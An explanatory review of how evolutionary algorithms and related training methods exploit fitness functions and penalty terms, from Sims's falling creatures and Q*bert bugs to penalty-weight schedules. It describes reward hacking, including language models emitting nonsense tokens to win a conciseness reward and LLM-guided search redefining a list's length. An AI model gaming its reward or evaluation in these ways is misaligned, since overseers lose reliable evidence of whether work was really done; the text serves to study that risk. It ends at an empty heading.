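# How evolutionary algorithms exploit fitness functions and the penalties added to them

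## Evolutionary algorithms, fitness functions and penalties

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modeled on natural selection. It scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, varies them to make a new population, and repeats. Engineers use it for things that are easier to score than to design by hand, such as robot gaits, lenses and computer programs. The fitness function is the rule that scores each candidate, and its scores are the only information the algorithm has about what the designer wants.

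Candidates often score well without doing what the designer wanted. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, encountered this problem in 1994 when he evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Their bodies were connected blocks, small neural networks drove the joints, and the bodies and networks evolved together. Sims wanted creatures that moved over land, so he scored each one on its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that this produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

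Tall bodies score well because they move further when they fall. When a uniform tower of height *h* tips over about its foot, its centre of mass moves sideways by roughly *h*/2, so its average speed over ten seconds is about *h*/20 per second, without any muscles. Doubling the height therefore doubles the score. A crawling body, by contrast, needs limbs and a controller that suit each other before it can travel any distance.

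Sims changed the test without changing the fitness formula. Before scoring began, he ran each simulation with friction and muscle forces switched off until the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum height. Towers therefore fell before scoring and earned nothing for the fall. Creatures evolved under this procedure shuffled, hopped, or pulled themselves along like inchworms. A height limit would also have stopped the towers, but it would have ruled out tall bodies that could walk.

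### The loop and what it measures

Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, writes that any evolutionary algorithm needs a way to represent candidates, a starting population, an evaluation function, a procedure for choosing parents, operators that alter the offspring, and settings such as the population size. In Sims's system, a branching graph encoded each creature's body and network. Populations usually held 300 creatures. The top fifth survived each generation, and their offspring filled the empty places, with higher scorers producing more. Some offspring were altered copies of one parent, and others combined two. Runs lasted 50 to 100 generations.

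Nothing in that loop refers to walking. Walking was Sims's intended goal, but the fitness function measured how far a centre of mass moved in a given time. A good walker scores well on that measure, but so does a falling tower. Lehman and colleagues compare selection by a fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. The comparison is partly apt, but a breeder would notice if the fastest horse was falling rather than running, and a fitness function that measures only speed would not detect the difference.

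Besides the formula, the score depends on the simulator, the sensors, the test cases, the starting position and the scoring code, which together make up the evaluator. Sims's settling phase was a patch, a change to the fitness function or evaluator that stops an exploit someone has already seen. Sims also had to patch faults in the simulated physics that his swimming and jumping creatures exploited.

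### Exploits, failures and valid surprises

The falling towers are an example of specification gaming. Its usual definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An exploit is a particular behaviour or design that does this. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, more often call it reward hacking.

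An exploit differs from a merely poor solution because it scores well. A creature that twitches on the spot instead of walking scores poorly, so selection removes it within a generation or so. The algorithm keeps an exploit and breeds from it, and a designer who watches only the score will think the run is going well.

Telling an exploit from a valid surprise is harder. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms, small self-copying programs, to follow a trail of nutrients. Organisms scored higher for covering more of the trail and lower for stepping off it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. One run produced an organism that got a perfect score by using a step counter to stop exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, which it was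 for that trail. If the researchers had wanted organisms that could follow a trail of any length, a fixed count would look more like a memorised answer.

People who collect these cases have disagreed about another one. Antoine Cully and colleagues were building a repertoire of gaits that a damaged six-legged robot could fall back on. Their algorithm looked for the fastest gait at every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground all the time, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues also put this among the legitimate solutions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later collection that shares two authors with theirs, lists it with Sims's towers as one of several "exploitative behaviors". Both readings are defensible.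 A robot with six broken feet could use the gait, which fits the purpose of the project, but someone who wanted an upright walker would call it a cheat.

Krakovna and colleagues place undesirable and desirable novel solutions on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish between them. Their undesirable example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over. Their desirable example is Move 37, an unorthodox move that the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Judging a solution requires a fuller statement of the intended goal than the fitness function provides, and usually nobody has written one down, so in practice the experimenters decide when they watch the result.

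### Penalty terms

Designers who know of something they do not want can write it into the score. The common form is

score = reward − weight × measured violation

The second part, the penalty term, lowers the score when the evaluator measures a specified unwanted event, such as a collision. The penalty weight is the number of points deducted per unit of that event. Suppose a wheeled robot earns one point per metre and loses two points per collision. A robot that travels ten metres with one collision scores 8, and one that travels twelve metres with three collisions scores 6, so selection favours the robot with fewer collisions. If each collision deducted only a quarter of a point, selection would favour the robot that travelled farther.

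Constraints with a numerical limit fit the same form. If a design must satisfy *g*(*x*) ≤ 0, where *g* might be the stress in a beam minus the stress it can bear, the violation is max(0, *g*(*x*)), which is zero for any design within the limit and grows the further a design exceeds it. Designers often square this quantity. If there are several constraints, each gets its own weight and the penalties are added together.

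Coello Coello's reason for adding a penalty is that evolutionary algorithms are unconstrained optimisers. Variation can produce candidates that break a problem's limits, and almost every real problem has limits, so someone must build them into the fitness function. One alternative is to reject every candidate that breaks a rule, as Sims did by giving a fitness of zero to creatures with too many parts. This works when plenty of candidates obey the rules from the start. In heavily constrained problems, the first population may contain no valid candidates, and if they all score zero, selection cannot favour any of them. A graded penalty still ranks invalid candidates by how badly they fail, so the search can begin outside the permitted region and move into it.

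Designers also add penalties as patches, after a run has produced something they dislike. Either way, the penalty is part of the fitness function and, like the rest of it, covers only events that somebody thought to name. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Presumably nobody had penalised that thickness because no optical engineer would propose it. The penalty also depends on the *measured* violation, so a collision that the evaluator doesn't detect incurs no penalty, whatever the weight.

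### When the candidates are programs

In genetic programming the candidates are computer programs. Classical systems assemble them from a fixed set of functions and inputs, change them at random or swap pieces between two parents, then run the new programs and score what they do. *X-evolve* (2025) describes the main difficulty as defining the search space and finding mutation rules that suit the problem, which often takes expert insight.

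LLM-guided evolutionary search uses a large language model to generate variations. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) credits two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, with establishing the approach, and lists a growing number of open-source successors. *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026) describes the generic loop, in which the system samples earlier programs from a store, builds a prompt from them, asks the model for a new program, runs it to obtain a reward, and stores the program with its reward. In a trial on software that reduces errors in quantum computing, 100 rounds produced three programs that improved the reward, the best of which cut runtime by 19.9%.

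Using a language model for the variation step is a large change from random mutation, which alters a program without using any information about it. A model trained on a great deal of code can rewrite a whole function in a way that makes sense, so *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) calls its mutations and recombinations "learned proposal operators". Selection works as it did for Sims, with a numerical score determining which candidates supply material for the next ones. Dharna and colleagues point out an added risk with programs, which run on the same computer that scores them and can sometimes interfere with the scoring.

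### Two collections of cases

Much of what outsiders know about these exploits comes from two collections. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised the first, which appeared online in 2018 and in a journal in 2020. They asked for stories on the digital evolution community's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers who had run the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors. The anecdotes fall into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs in software or hardware, solutions that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. Exploits belong to the first two groups. The other two, about half of the collection, contain mostly valid results.

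*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, extends the project to machine learning in general. Its 26 anecdotes represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and ten come from published papers, interviews and posts. Most concern reinforcement learning or language models, and only a handful involve evolution. Dharna and colleagues mostly chose surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else, and left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour.

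These are good sources for how an exploit works. Experimenters usually explain what the score measured, what resulted and how they fixed the problem, and one well-described case is enough to prove that a given kind of failure can happen. But these sources cannot be used to estimate how often it happens. The 2026 call asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and the organisers also approached people they knew had such a story, so experiments that went as planned were left out. Nobody knows how many experiments lie behind the 90 submissions of 2018 either. It could be a few thousand or several million, which would give very different rates of exploits.

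Ordinary papers, by contrast, underreport these surprises. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers conventionally report only their final, successful experiments, so a fitness function that took five attempts appears in print as if it had worked the first time. Both collections conclude that surprises of this kind are common. That may well be right, but the conclusion rests more on the experience of people who have run these systems for decades than on the number of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues leave it to future surveys to measure how common the surprises are, and those surveys would still depend on researchers reporting their own surprise.

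A better estimate would need complete logs of many runs, including uneventful ones. LLM-guided systems make such logs easier to obtain because they store each program with its score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* analyses traces from four of these systems to learn how programs improve or stagnate, but counting exploits in the same records would also require someone to check whether the high-scoring programs meet the intended goal.

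## How selection finds an exploit and spreads it

An exploit arises by chance, either in the random starting population or when the algorithm combines and mutates parents. The algorithm cannot look for one, because it has no representation of what the designer wanted. The exploit gets a high score, and the algorithm chooses the next parents by that score, with no record of how a candidate got it.

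### From one candidate to the whole population

Suppose a mutation gives one candidate in a population of 100 an exploit that outscores the other 99. The selection rule is a binary tournament, a common choice. To fill each place in the next generation, the algorithm draws two candidates at random (the same one can come up twice) and copies the higher scorer. A place goes to an ordinary candidate only if both draws are ordinary. If the exploit's share of the population is *p*, that happens with probability (1 − *p*)², so the exploit's expected share in the next generation is

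1 − (1 − *p*)²

Leave further mutation aside for the moment, and assume that each generation matches its expectation exactly. The exploit then spreads as follows:

| Generation | Expected share with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 14.9% |
| 5 | 27.5% |
| 6 | 47.4% |
| 7 | 72.4% |
| 8 | 92.4% |
| 9 | 99.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

Selection makes 200 draws to fill 100 places, so each candidate comes up twice on average. The exploit wins whenever it comes up, so its share roughly doubles each generation while it is rare. By generation 9, the population holds fewer than one ordinary candidate on average. A genuine improvement would spread at the same rate, so the experimenter can't tell from a fast takeover which of the two has happened. In one 2026 audit of evolved programs, the 69 highest-ranked programs were all the same exploit.

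A single copy can be lost by chance. The probability that none of the 200 draws selects it is 0.99²⁰⁰, about 13%, and counting losses in later generations, the exploit dies out in roughly one run in five. Many algorithms remove this risk by carrying the best candidates over unchanged, as Sims did with his top fifth. Under that rule, in a population of 100 where the survivors contribute equally to the next generation, an exploit grows from 1 copy to 5, then 25, then all 100 in three generations.

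In tournament selection, an exploit that wins by 1% spreads as fast as one that wins by a factor of ten. If offspring are instead allocated in proportion to score, the margin matters. An exploit that scores ten times the ordinary score would rise from 1% of the population to 9%, 50% and 91% in three generations, while one that scores only 10% more would need about 48 generations to reach half.

Mutation slows the spread of an exploit by breaking some of its copies. If a fraction *u* of copies lose the exploit, its share of the population under the tournament rule settles at 2 − 1/(1 − *u*). That share is 89% when *u* is 10%. When *u* is 50% or more, the share is zero, and the exploit cannot spread however well it scores. Selection therefore favours crude behaviours that still work after small changes over delicate ones that don't.

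### Why exploits often come first

The clearest example of this advantage involves no cheating. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small physical robots, each with two wheels, two motors and two light sensors, to drive towards a light. The textbook design, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, so that light on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot left. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the strength of the connections between sensors and wheels, partly to see whether it would arrive at Braitenberg's design.

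The robots reached the light, but often not in the way Braitenberg's design does. Some backed into it. Others spun in lopsided circles that tightened or loosened with the light, so that the loops drifted towards the source. Lehman and colleagues report that Watson and Ficici analysed the result and found that an extremely large part of the space of possible connection strengths produced spinning. Braitenberg's design occupies a tiny part of that space because it needs a delicate balance between slight clockwise and slight anticlockwise turns.

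For example, suppose 30% of random settings spin and 0.1% steer properly. A random starting population of 100 then contains about 30 spinners and has a 90% chance of containing no steerers. Selection spends its first generations choosing among spinners and improving them. Most mutated spinners still spin, so few copies are lost.

Spinning was a valid solution, because Watson and Ficici wanted robots that reached the light and the spinning robots did. They also kept working at high motor speeds, where the classical design could not adjust quickly enough. They coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often. The case shows that the search is biased towards whatever behaviour is plentiful, which here happened to be a good one.

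The same bias produces exploits when the plentiful behaviour is one the designer did not want. Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the intended outcome. They generalise from anecdotes and do not measure how much of each search space the exploits occupied. Their claim is still plausible, because an intended behaviour usually has to meet several requirements, and an exploit can skip those the fitness function does not measure. Some exploits also improve in small steps from the start, as Sims's falling towers did.

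Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune ran into this kind of simple exploit while studying how neural networks can learn new things without losing what they already knew. They presented each network with a series of objects several times, some food and some poison, and rewarded or punished it for eating them. They randomised which objects were edible in every generation, so evolution could not build the answers in and each network would have to learn them during its lifetime.

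Some of the best networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their inputs. They scored as if they had learned which objects were poisonous, though they did not receive the information needed to tell the objects apart. Lehman and colleagues explain that food and poison always alternated, so a network could be right every time just by eating after a poison and abstaining after a food.

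This exploit was simpler than learning and probably scored better. A network that learned would have to try each unfamiliar object to find out whether to eat it, and would be punished for every poison it tried. A network that followed the alternation could make about one mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by presenting the objects in random order, so the last result no longer helped predict the next.

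An exploit is also harder to displace if it appears first. Suppose a falling tower scores 10, a good walker would score 12, and the first clumsy walker to appear scores 2. Once towers fill the population, the clumsy walker loses every tournament against them and leaves almost no offspring, so clumsy walkers never evolve into good ones. The algorithm ends up with towers even though the fitness function ranks a good walker higher. Novelty search, which selects candidates for being different from earlier ones, is one attempt to preserve such intermediate forms.

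Which exploits are plentiful depends on the variation step, and a language model can write a trick with several parts in a single edit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure and attributes the ingenuity of some hacks to the model that writes the mutations. One user's run produced a new kind of list with its own definition of "length". A mutation operator that swaps random fragments of code would be very unlikely to produce that.

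### Two bugs in Q\*bert

Exploits can also be obscure. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it and other Atari games with an evolution strategy, an evolutionary algorithm that makes many noisy copies of a network's weights, scores them, and moves the weights towards an average of the copies that did well. The fitness was the game score.

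Their networks found two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. The game awards points for killing the enemy and fails to deduct a life, so the player can repeat the trick until the time limit of 100,000 frames. In the second, which was new, the player completes the first level in a particular sequence and the game does not advance. The platforms blink, and the player collects points continuously while wandering about. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

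The second bug shows that exploits can be hard to find. It takes a specific series of moves, and people had played Q\*bert for decades without reporting it. The network that used it also did so unreliably, ending with a low score in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starting conditions. *Back to Basics* gives its average as 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, so the other eight games must have averaged somewhere near a million. The two other Q\*bert results listed for the same method and the same five hours of training average about 16,700 and 5,100, so most of the time the search did not find the bug.

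Exploits often appear early because they are simple, but a rare exploit only has to be found by chance in one run if it scores high enough. Any selection rule that favours high scorers will keep an exploit that scores 40 times the previous record.

### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train networks to play Atari games, and for about the past year they have been comparing it with evolution strategies on language models. Some argue that models trained with evolution strategies exploit flaws in their objectives less. The evidence comes mainly from Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, to give concise answers in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. The reward depended on how concise an answer was, not whether it was right, so the model could score well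 with short, wrong answers.

For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of answers from the model and makes the above-average ones more likely. They added a penalty, weighted by β, for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. With β at 0 or 0.01, the model trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsensical symbols instead of words. Higher values of β prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and produced no hacking, although its rewards were about as high.

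| Method | Penalty weight β | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

This difference is real, but it comes from one model, one task and four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues say GRPO hacked "sometimes" without giving a count, and they left the hacked runs out of the averages. That may be why GRPO's divergence looks lowest with no penalty. Four clean runs are also weak evidence that a method doesn't hack, because a method that hacks in a quarter of runs would still produce four clean ones about a third of the time.

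Their explanation has two parts. GRPO explores by choosing each word at random, so it has many chances per answer to stumble on a single token that pays. The evolution strategy adds noise to the model's weights once and then generates the whole answer deterministically. It also optimises something different, the average reward over a cloud of nearby models:

F_σ(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

Here θ is the model's weights, ε is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. A hack that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds almost nothing to this average, because it fails in models with slightly different weights.

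The update rule shows how strong this effect can be. At each step the algorithm makes *N* noisy copies and scores them, then changes the weights by

(α/*N*) × the sum of Zᵢεᵢ

where Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which copy *i* beat the group's average, and α is the step size. Qiu and colleagues mostly used 30 copies and set α to half of σ. Suppose one copy lands on an exploit and the other 29 tie. Its Z is then √29, about 5.4, however enormous its reward, and the model moves only about 9% of the way towards it. If the exploit pays nothing at that distance, the move gains nothing, and the next 30 copies start from a model that doesn't have the exploit. In the tournament example the same lucky candidate would have been copied whole.

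Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) confirm in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, a paper from the same laboratory, that this works very differently from breeding the best copies. They trained language models on Sudoku and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found long stretches in which every noisy copy scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. The copies' relative scores still indicated which directions were better, and averaging cancelled much of the noise. Moving the parent toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to normal size, also improved it, but by less.

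Averaging doesn't protect against an exploit that many nearby models share, because a faulty reward then pushes most of the copies in the same wrong direction. The Q\*bert result shows that an evolution strategy can find even an exploit that is hard to trigger. That experiment used much smaller networks and a different variant of the algorithm, so it doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' result, but it does count against their broader statement that the method is "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking".

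Replies in 2026 have mostly disputed a related claim, that evolution strategies stay close to the original model without a penalty. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models on four tasks, and GRPO did better than the evolution strategy in seven of the eight comparisons. Under the evolution strategy, one model's accuracy on an older skill fell by about 10% from its best, and kept falling after performance on the new task had stopped improving. The evolution strategy moved that model's weights roughly a thousand times further than GRPO did.

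Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the evolution strategy was more accurate than GRPO on all four tasks when they ran it for long enough. But when they trained a model on one task after another, the evolution strategy changed its answers on the other tasks more than GRPO did. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 units of KL divergence, against 0.01 for GRPO. They had switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so the penalty cannot have caused the gap. On the first task alone, the evolution strategy diverged less than GRPO, as Qiu and colleagues had also found. Hoy, Wang and Pan conclude that the evolution strategy's advantage "is not universal".

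Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) partly defend the method in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They found that most of the large movement in the weights had little effect on performance, and they attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. They also found that GRPO narrows what a model does. In 15 of 18 comparisons on easier training data, a GRPO-trained model given 16 or 32 attempts at a problem was less likely than the original model to solve it at least once. The evolution strategy improved on the original model on average. A method that concentrates on whatever has scored well could also concentrate on a hack, which would fit the conciseness result, but these three papers covered accuracy, forgetting and diversity, and none was designed to repeat the hacking test.

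In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared how well reinforcement learning and a population search find loopholes. They built 72 simulated settings whose written rules contained known gaps, and gave each method the same number of attempts. The population search, EvoPrompt, used a language model to mutate and recombine written strategies without changing the model's weights. On rules based on real regulations, reinforcement learning found 61% of the known loopholes and EvoPrompt found 53%. On invented rules in realistic settings, both found 52%. When the same invented rules were moved to fictional worlds, EvoPrompt found 59% and reinforcement learning 52%. The language model that graded the strategies rated EvoPrompt's as less feasible on all three sets, so some of the loopholes it found may be worth less than the percentages suggest.

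The ordering changes with the task, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) would predict. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that the severity of reward hacking depends on how the behaviours a method can reach match the evaluator's errors, and on how much searching the method can do. An evolution strategy with small steps has trouble reaching an exploit confined to a tiny region of weights. GRPO can reach one through a single odd token, and a language model rewriting programs can reach one by redefining a list. Whether any of them reaches an exploit in a given run depends on which errors the evaluator contains.

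## How the size and form of a penalty change what evolves

A designer who adds a penalty term must decide how many points to deduct and for what. In symbols, the penalised score is

F = f − λp

where *f* is the reward, *p* the measured violation and λ the penalty weight. The method is older than evolutionary algorithms. Coello Coello traces it to Courant's work in the 1940s and calls the choice of weights its main drawback. Two decades after that survey, *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (2023) makes the same complaint: the weight must be neither too big nor too small, and the right value usually depends on the problem.

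### One robot, four drivers

In this example, the wheeled robot again earns 1 point per metre, but it now loses λ points per collision. A fast driver covers 20 metres with 4 collisions, while a careful driver, which the designer wants, covers 12 metres with none. Early in the run, the population contains only clumsy drivers, which cover 5 metres with 3 collisions, and motionless robots, which score 0.

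| Weight λ | Fast driver | Careful driver | Clumsy driver | Motionless robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 12 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 12.8 | 12 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 12 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −20 | 12 | −25 | 0 |

The careful driver beats the fast one when 12 > 20 − 4λ, so λ must exceed 2. The clumsy driver beats the motionless robot when 5 − 3λ > 0, so λ must be below about 1.67. No fixed weight satisfies both conditions, and weights between 1.67 and 2 satisfy neither. A weight of 2.5 ranks the careful driver above the fast one, but neither exists at the start of the run, when selection favours the robots that do nothing.

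A collision raises a robot's score only if it brings more extra metres than the weight subtracts. The fast driver gains 8 metres over the careful one for 4 collisions, or 2 metres per collision, so the weight must be above 2 for the careful driver to score higher. The clumsy driver gains only 1.67 metres per collision over standing still, so the weight must be below 1.67 for it to outscore a motionless robot. No weight meets both conditions. If the clumsy driver hit two things instead of three, it would gain 2.5 metres per collision, and any weight between 2 and 2.5 would work. The conflict would also disappear if some robot in the first population crept forward one metre without touching anything, because that robot outscores a motionless one at every weight. Designers seldom know these distances and collision counts before the run.

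Coello Coello describes the minimum penalty rule, which sets the penalty weight just above the level at which candidates that break the rules stop winning. In the driving example that means just over 2, which is still too high for the clumsy driver. The weight is kept low because the best designs often lie at the edge of what the rules permit, and a heavy penalty drives the population away from that edge early on. A heavy penalty also stops the population from crossing a forbidden region to reach a better permitted one. With a very light penalty, the search wastes time on candidates that break the rules. The minimum penalty rule is hard to apply because in many problems nobody knows where the edge is until a simulator has scored the candidates.

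Adjusting the weight may not produce the compromise a designer wants. Suppose there are also drivers with one, two and three collisions, and each extra collision adds 2 metres. A driver with *n* collisions scores 12 + (2 − λ)*n*. The driver with four collisions wins if the weight λ is below 2, and the driver with none wins if it is above 2. A designer who would accept one collision for 2 extra metres can get that driver only by chance, when λ is exactly 2 and all five drivers tie.

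Zheng (2024), in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, proves a general version of this for bit strings with two objectives, which agree at some positions and conflict at *k* others. The objectives have *k* + 1 best trade-offs, but if each weighting returns one solution, weighted sums reach at most three of them, however many weights the designer tries.

Turning one objective into a limit and penalising any shortfall can reach all of them, but only if the weight is large enough. For a limit ε, Zheng shows that the weight must exceed

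1/(ε + 1 − ⌈ε⌉)

where ⌈ε⌉ is ε rounded up to a whole number. Both objectives take whole-number values, so "at least 4" and "at least 3.1" permit exactly the same solutions. The first version needs a weight above 1. The second needs a weight above 10, because a solution that reaches 3 misses the limit by only 0.1 and gains a full point by doing so. Rewriting a limit in an equivalent form can therefore multiply the necessary weight by ten.

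### Changing the shape of the penalty

The penalty can grow with the square of the number of collisions instead of linearly. If the robot loses λ times that square, the clumsy driver loses 9λ and the fast driver loses 16λ. The clumsy driver now beats standing still when λ is below 0.556, and the careful driver beats the fast one when λ is above 0.5. A fixed weight of 0.53 satisfies both conditions, though the range of weights that do is narrow.

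A method by Homaifar and colleagues, reviewed by Coello Coello, sets several levels of violation and gives each its own coefficient. In the driving example, the designer could charge 1 point for each of the first three collisions and 6 for each one after that. The clumsy driver would score 2 and the fast driver 11, so the ranking would be correct from start to finish. But the designer would have to know that beginners hit things three times and fast drivers four to choose that threshold. The method also needs many parameters. Coello Coello counts 30 for six constraints with two levels each.

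Other designers multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks near obstacles, as Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada did with their evolved robots.

### Changing the weight during the run

If beginners need a low weight and experts a high one, the obvious remedy is to raise the weight during the run. Joines and Houck set it to (*Ct*)^α in generation *t*, with *C* = 0.5 and α = 1 or 2. With α = 1, the weight in the driving example would be 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the first three generations and would pass 2 after the fourth. That gives the clumsy drivers three generations to improve, which is probably too few. With *C* = 0.02, they would have 83 generations.

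A slow schedule can also fail, because fast drivers outscore careful ones while the weight is low and may take over the population. Once the weight passes 2, careful drivers would win if any were left or if mutation could produce them. Otherwise, the fast drivers keep winning until the weight reaches 5, when they start to score less than a motionless robot. Coello Coello reports roughly similar results from other researchers' tests of Joines and Houck's method, which usually settled on a solution that broke the rules or on a valid one far from the best.

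Kazarlis and Petridis compared six curves for increasing the penalty weight on two industrial problems, cutting stock material and scheduling power stations. A quadratic curve performed best overall, with the weight proportional to (*g*/*G*)² in generation *g* of *G*. If the final weight in the driving example were 3, this curve would keep the weight below 1.67 for about the first 75% of the run and above 2 for about the last 18%.

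Adaptive penalties change in response to the population rather than on a fixed schedule. Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule divides the penalty weight by one constant if the best candidates from the last *k* generations all obeyed the constraints, and multiplies it by a smaller constant if every one of them broke the constraints. Suppose those constants are 2 and 1.5, and the run starts at a weight of 3 with a population of motionless robots. They hit nothing, so after *k* generations the weight halves to 1.5 and clumsy drivers start to win. After another *k* generations of collisions, it rises to 2.25. An unimproved clumsy driver would now score −1.75 and lose to a motionless robot again, but a descendant that covers 10 metres with 3 collisions would score 3.25. The method works here if *k* generations are enough for that improvement to evolve.

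Smith and Tate's adaptive penalty, which Coit and Smith later refined, handles the driving example better. For a single constraint it is

(best score before penalties − best score among valid candidates) × (*p*/*T*)^k

where *T* is a tolerance, the amount of violation that the designer considers close to acceptable, and the exponent *k* sets the severity. At the start, the best score before penalties is the clumsy driver's 5 and the best valid score is 0. The clumsy driver therefore loses less than 5 points if *T* is above 3 collisions. When only fast and careful drivers remain in contention, the two scores are 20 and 12, and the fast driver loses more than 8 points if *T* is below 4. Any tolerance between 3 and 4 collisions ranks the drivers correctly at both stages.

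Coello Coello points out that if the best candidate before penalties is valid, the difference in the first bracket is zero, so the formula penalizes no invalid candidates in that generation. In the driving example, once a careful driver reached 20 metres, a driver that covered 20 metres with four collisions would tie with it.

Coello Coello also tried evolving the penalty weights. One population held candidate solutions, and a second held pairs of weights, one for the amount of violation and one for the number of constraints violated. Each pair's score depended on the solutions that evolved under it. Averaging over all those solutions would have made the score exploitable, because a very low weight lets invalid solutions keep high scores, which raises the pair's average. Coello Coello therefore averaged over only the valid solutions and added a bonus for how many there were.

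These methods can beat a constant weight. Crossley and Williams tested six penalty coefficients on four engineering problems. The changing coefficients did better than the constant one, and steady growth did best overall, though the best choice varied by problem. But each method replaces λ with other settings. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) lists the length of the observation window as a difficulty for adaptive penalties, and the need for four extra parameters as a difficulty for one kind of self-adaptive penalty.

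### Rejecting every violator

The harshest option gives every rule-breaker a score of zero. Michalewicz, in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, calls rejection the simplest approach and notes that evolution strategies used it. The careful driver would still score 12, and everything else would score 0. The clumsy driver, which scores −25 under a weight of 10, would now tie with the motionless robot instead of losing to it, but selection still wouldn't favor it.

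Even when valid candidates are plentiful, Coello Coello considers rejecting invalid ones suitable only if the valid ones form a single region without gaps or dents. In a heavily constrained reliability-design problem, Coit and Smith found that an adaptive penalty produced better final solutions than rejection did, and did so more consistently.

### Eight weights on simulated walkers

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested penalty weights from 0.00001 to 100, each ten times the last, on five simulated robots. Each robot earned reward for moving well, under a limit of 0.4 on the average torque its motors applied. The robots usually moved better but violated the limit more with weights of 0.1 or less than with weights of 1 or more. No single weight suited all five robots. A four-legged robot and a running one scored well with the two smallest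 weights, while a swimming robot did well with 0.1.

This is weaker evidence about evolution than it looks, because Hu and colleagues applied the penalty only to the reinforcement learner in a hybrid system. The learner trained on experience gathered by a population of evolved controllers. Those controllers were selected on reward alone, which meant that much of the experience came from controllers that were not penalized for exceeding the torque limit. With the larger penalty weights, the running robot's violations fell quickly at first, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 training steps. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to conflict between the evolved controllers and the learner.

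Their fix also counted violations when ranking the evolved controllers, and it adjusted the weights automatically, raising them when torque exceeded the limit and lowering them when it didn't. Of the methods they compared, only this one kept the hopping and swimming robots within the limit, and none kept the running robot or a two-legged walker within it.

### Wrong weight and wrong measure

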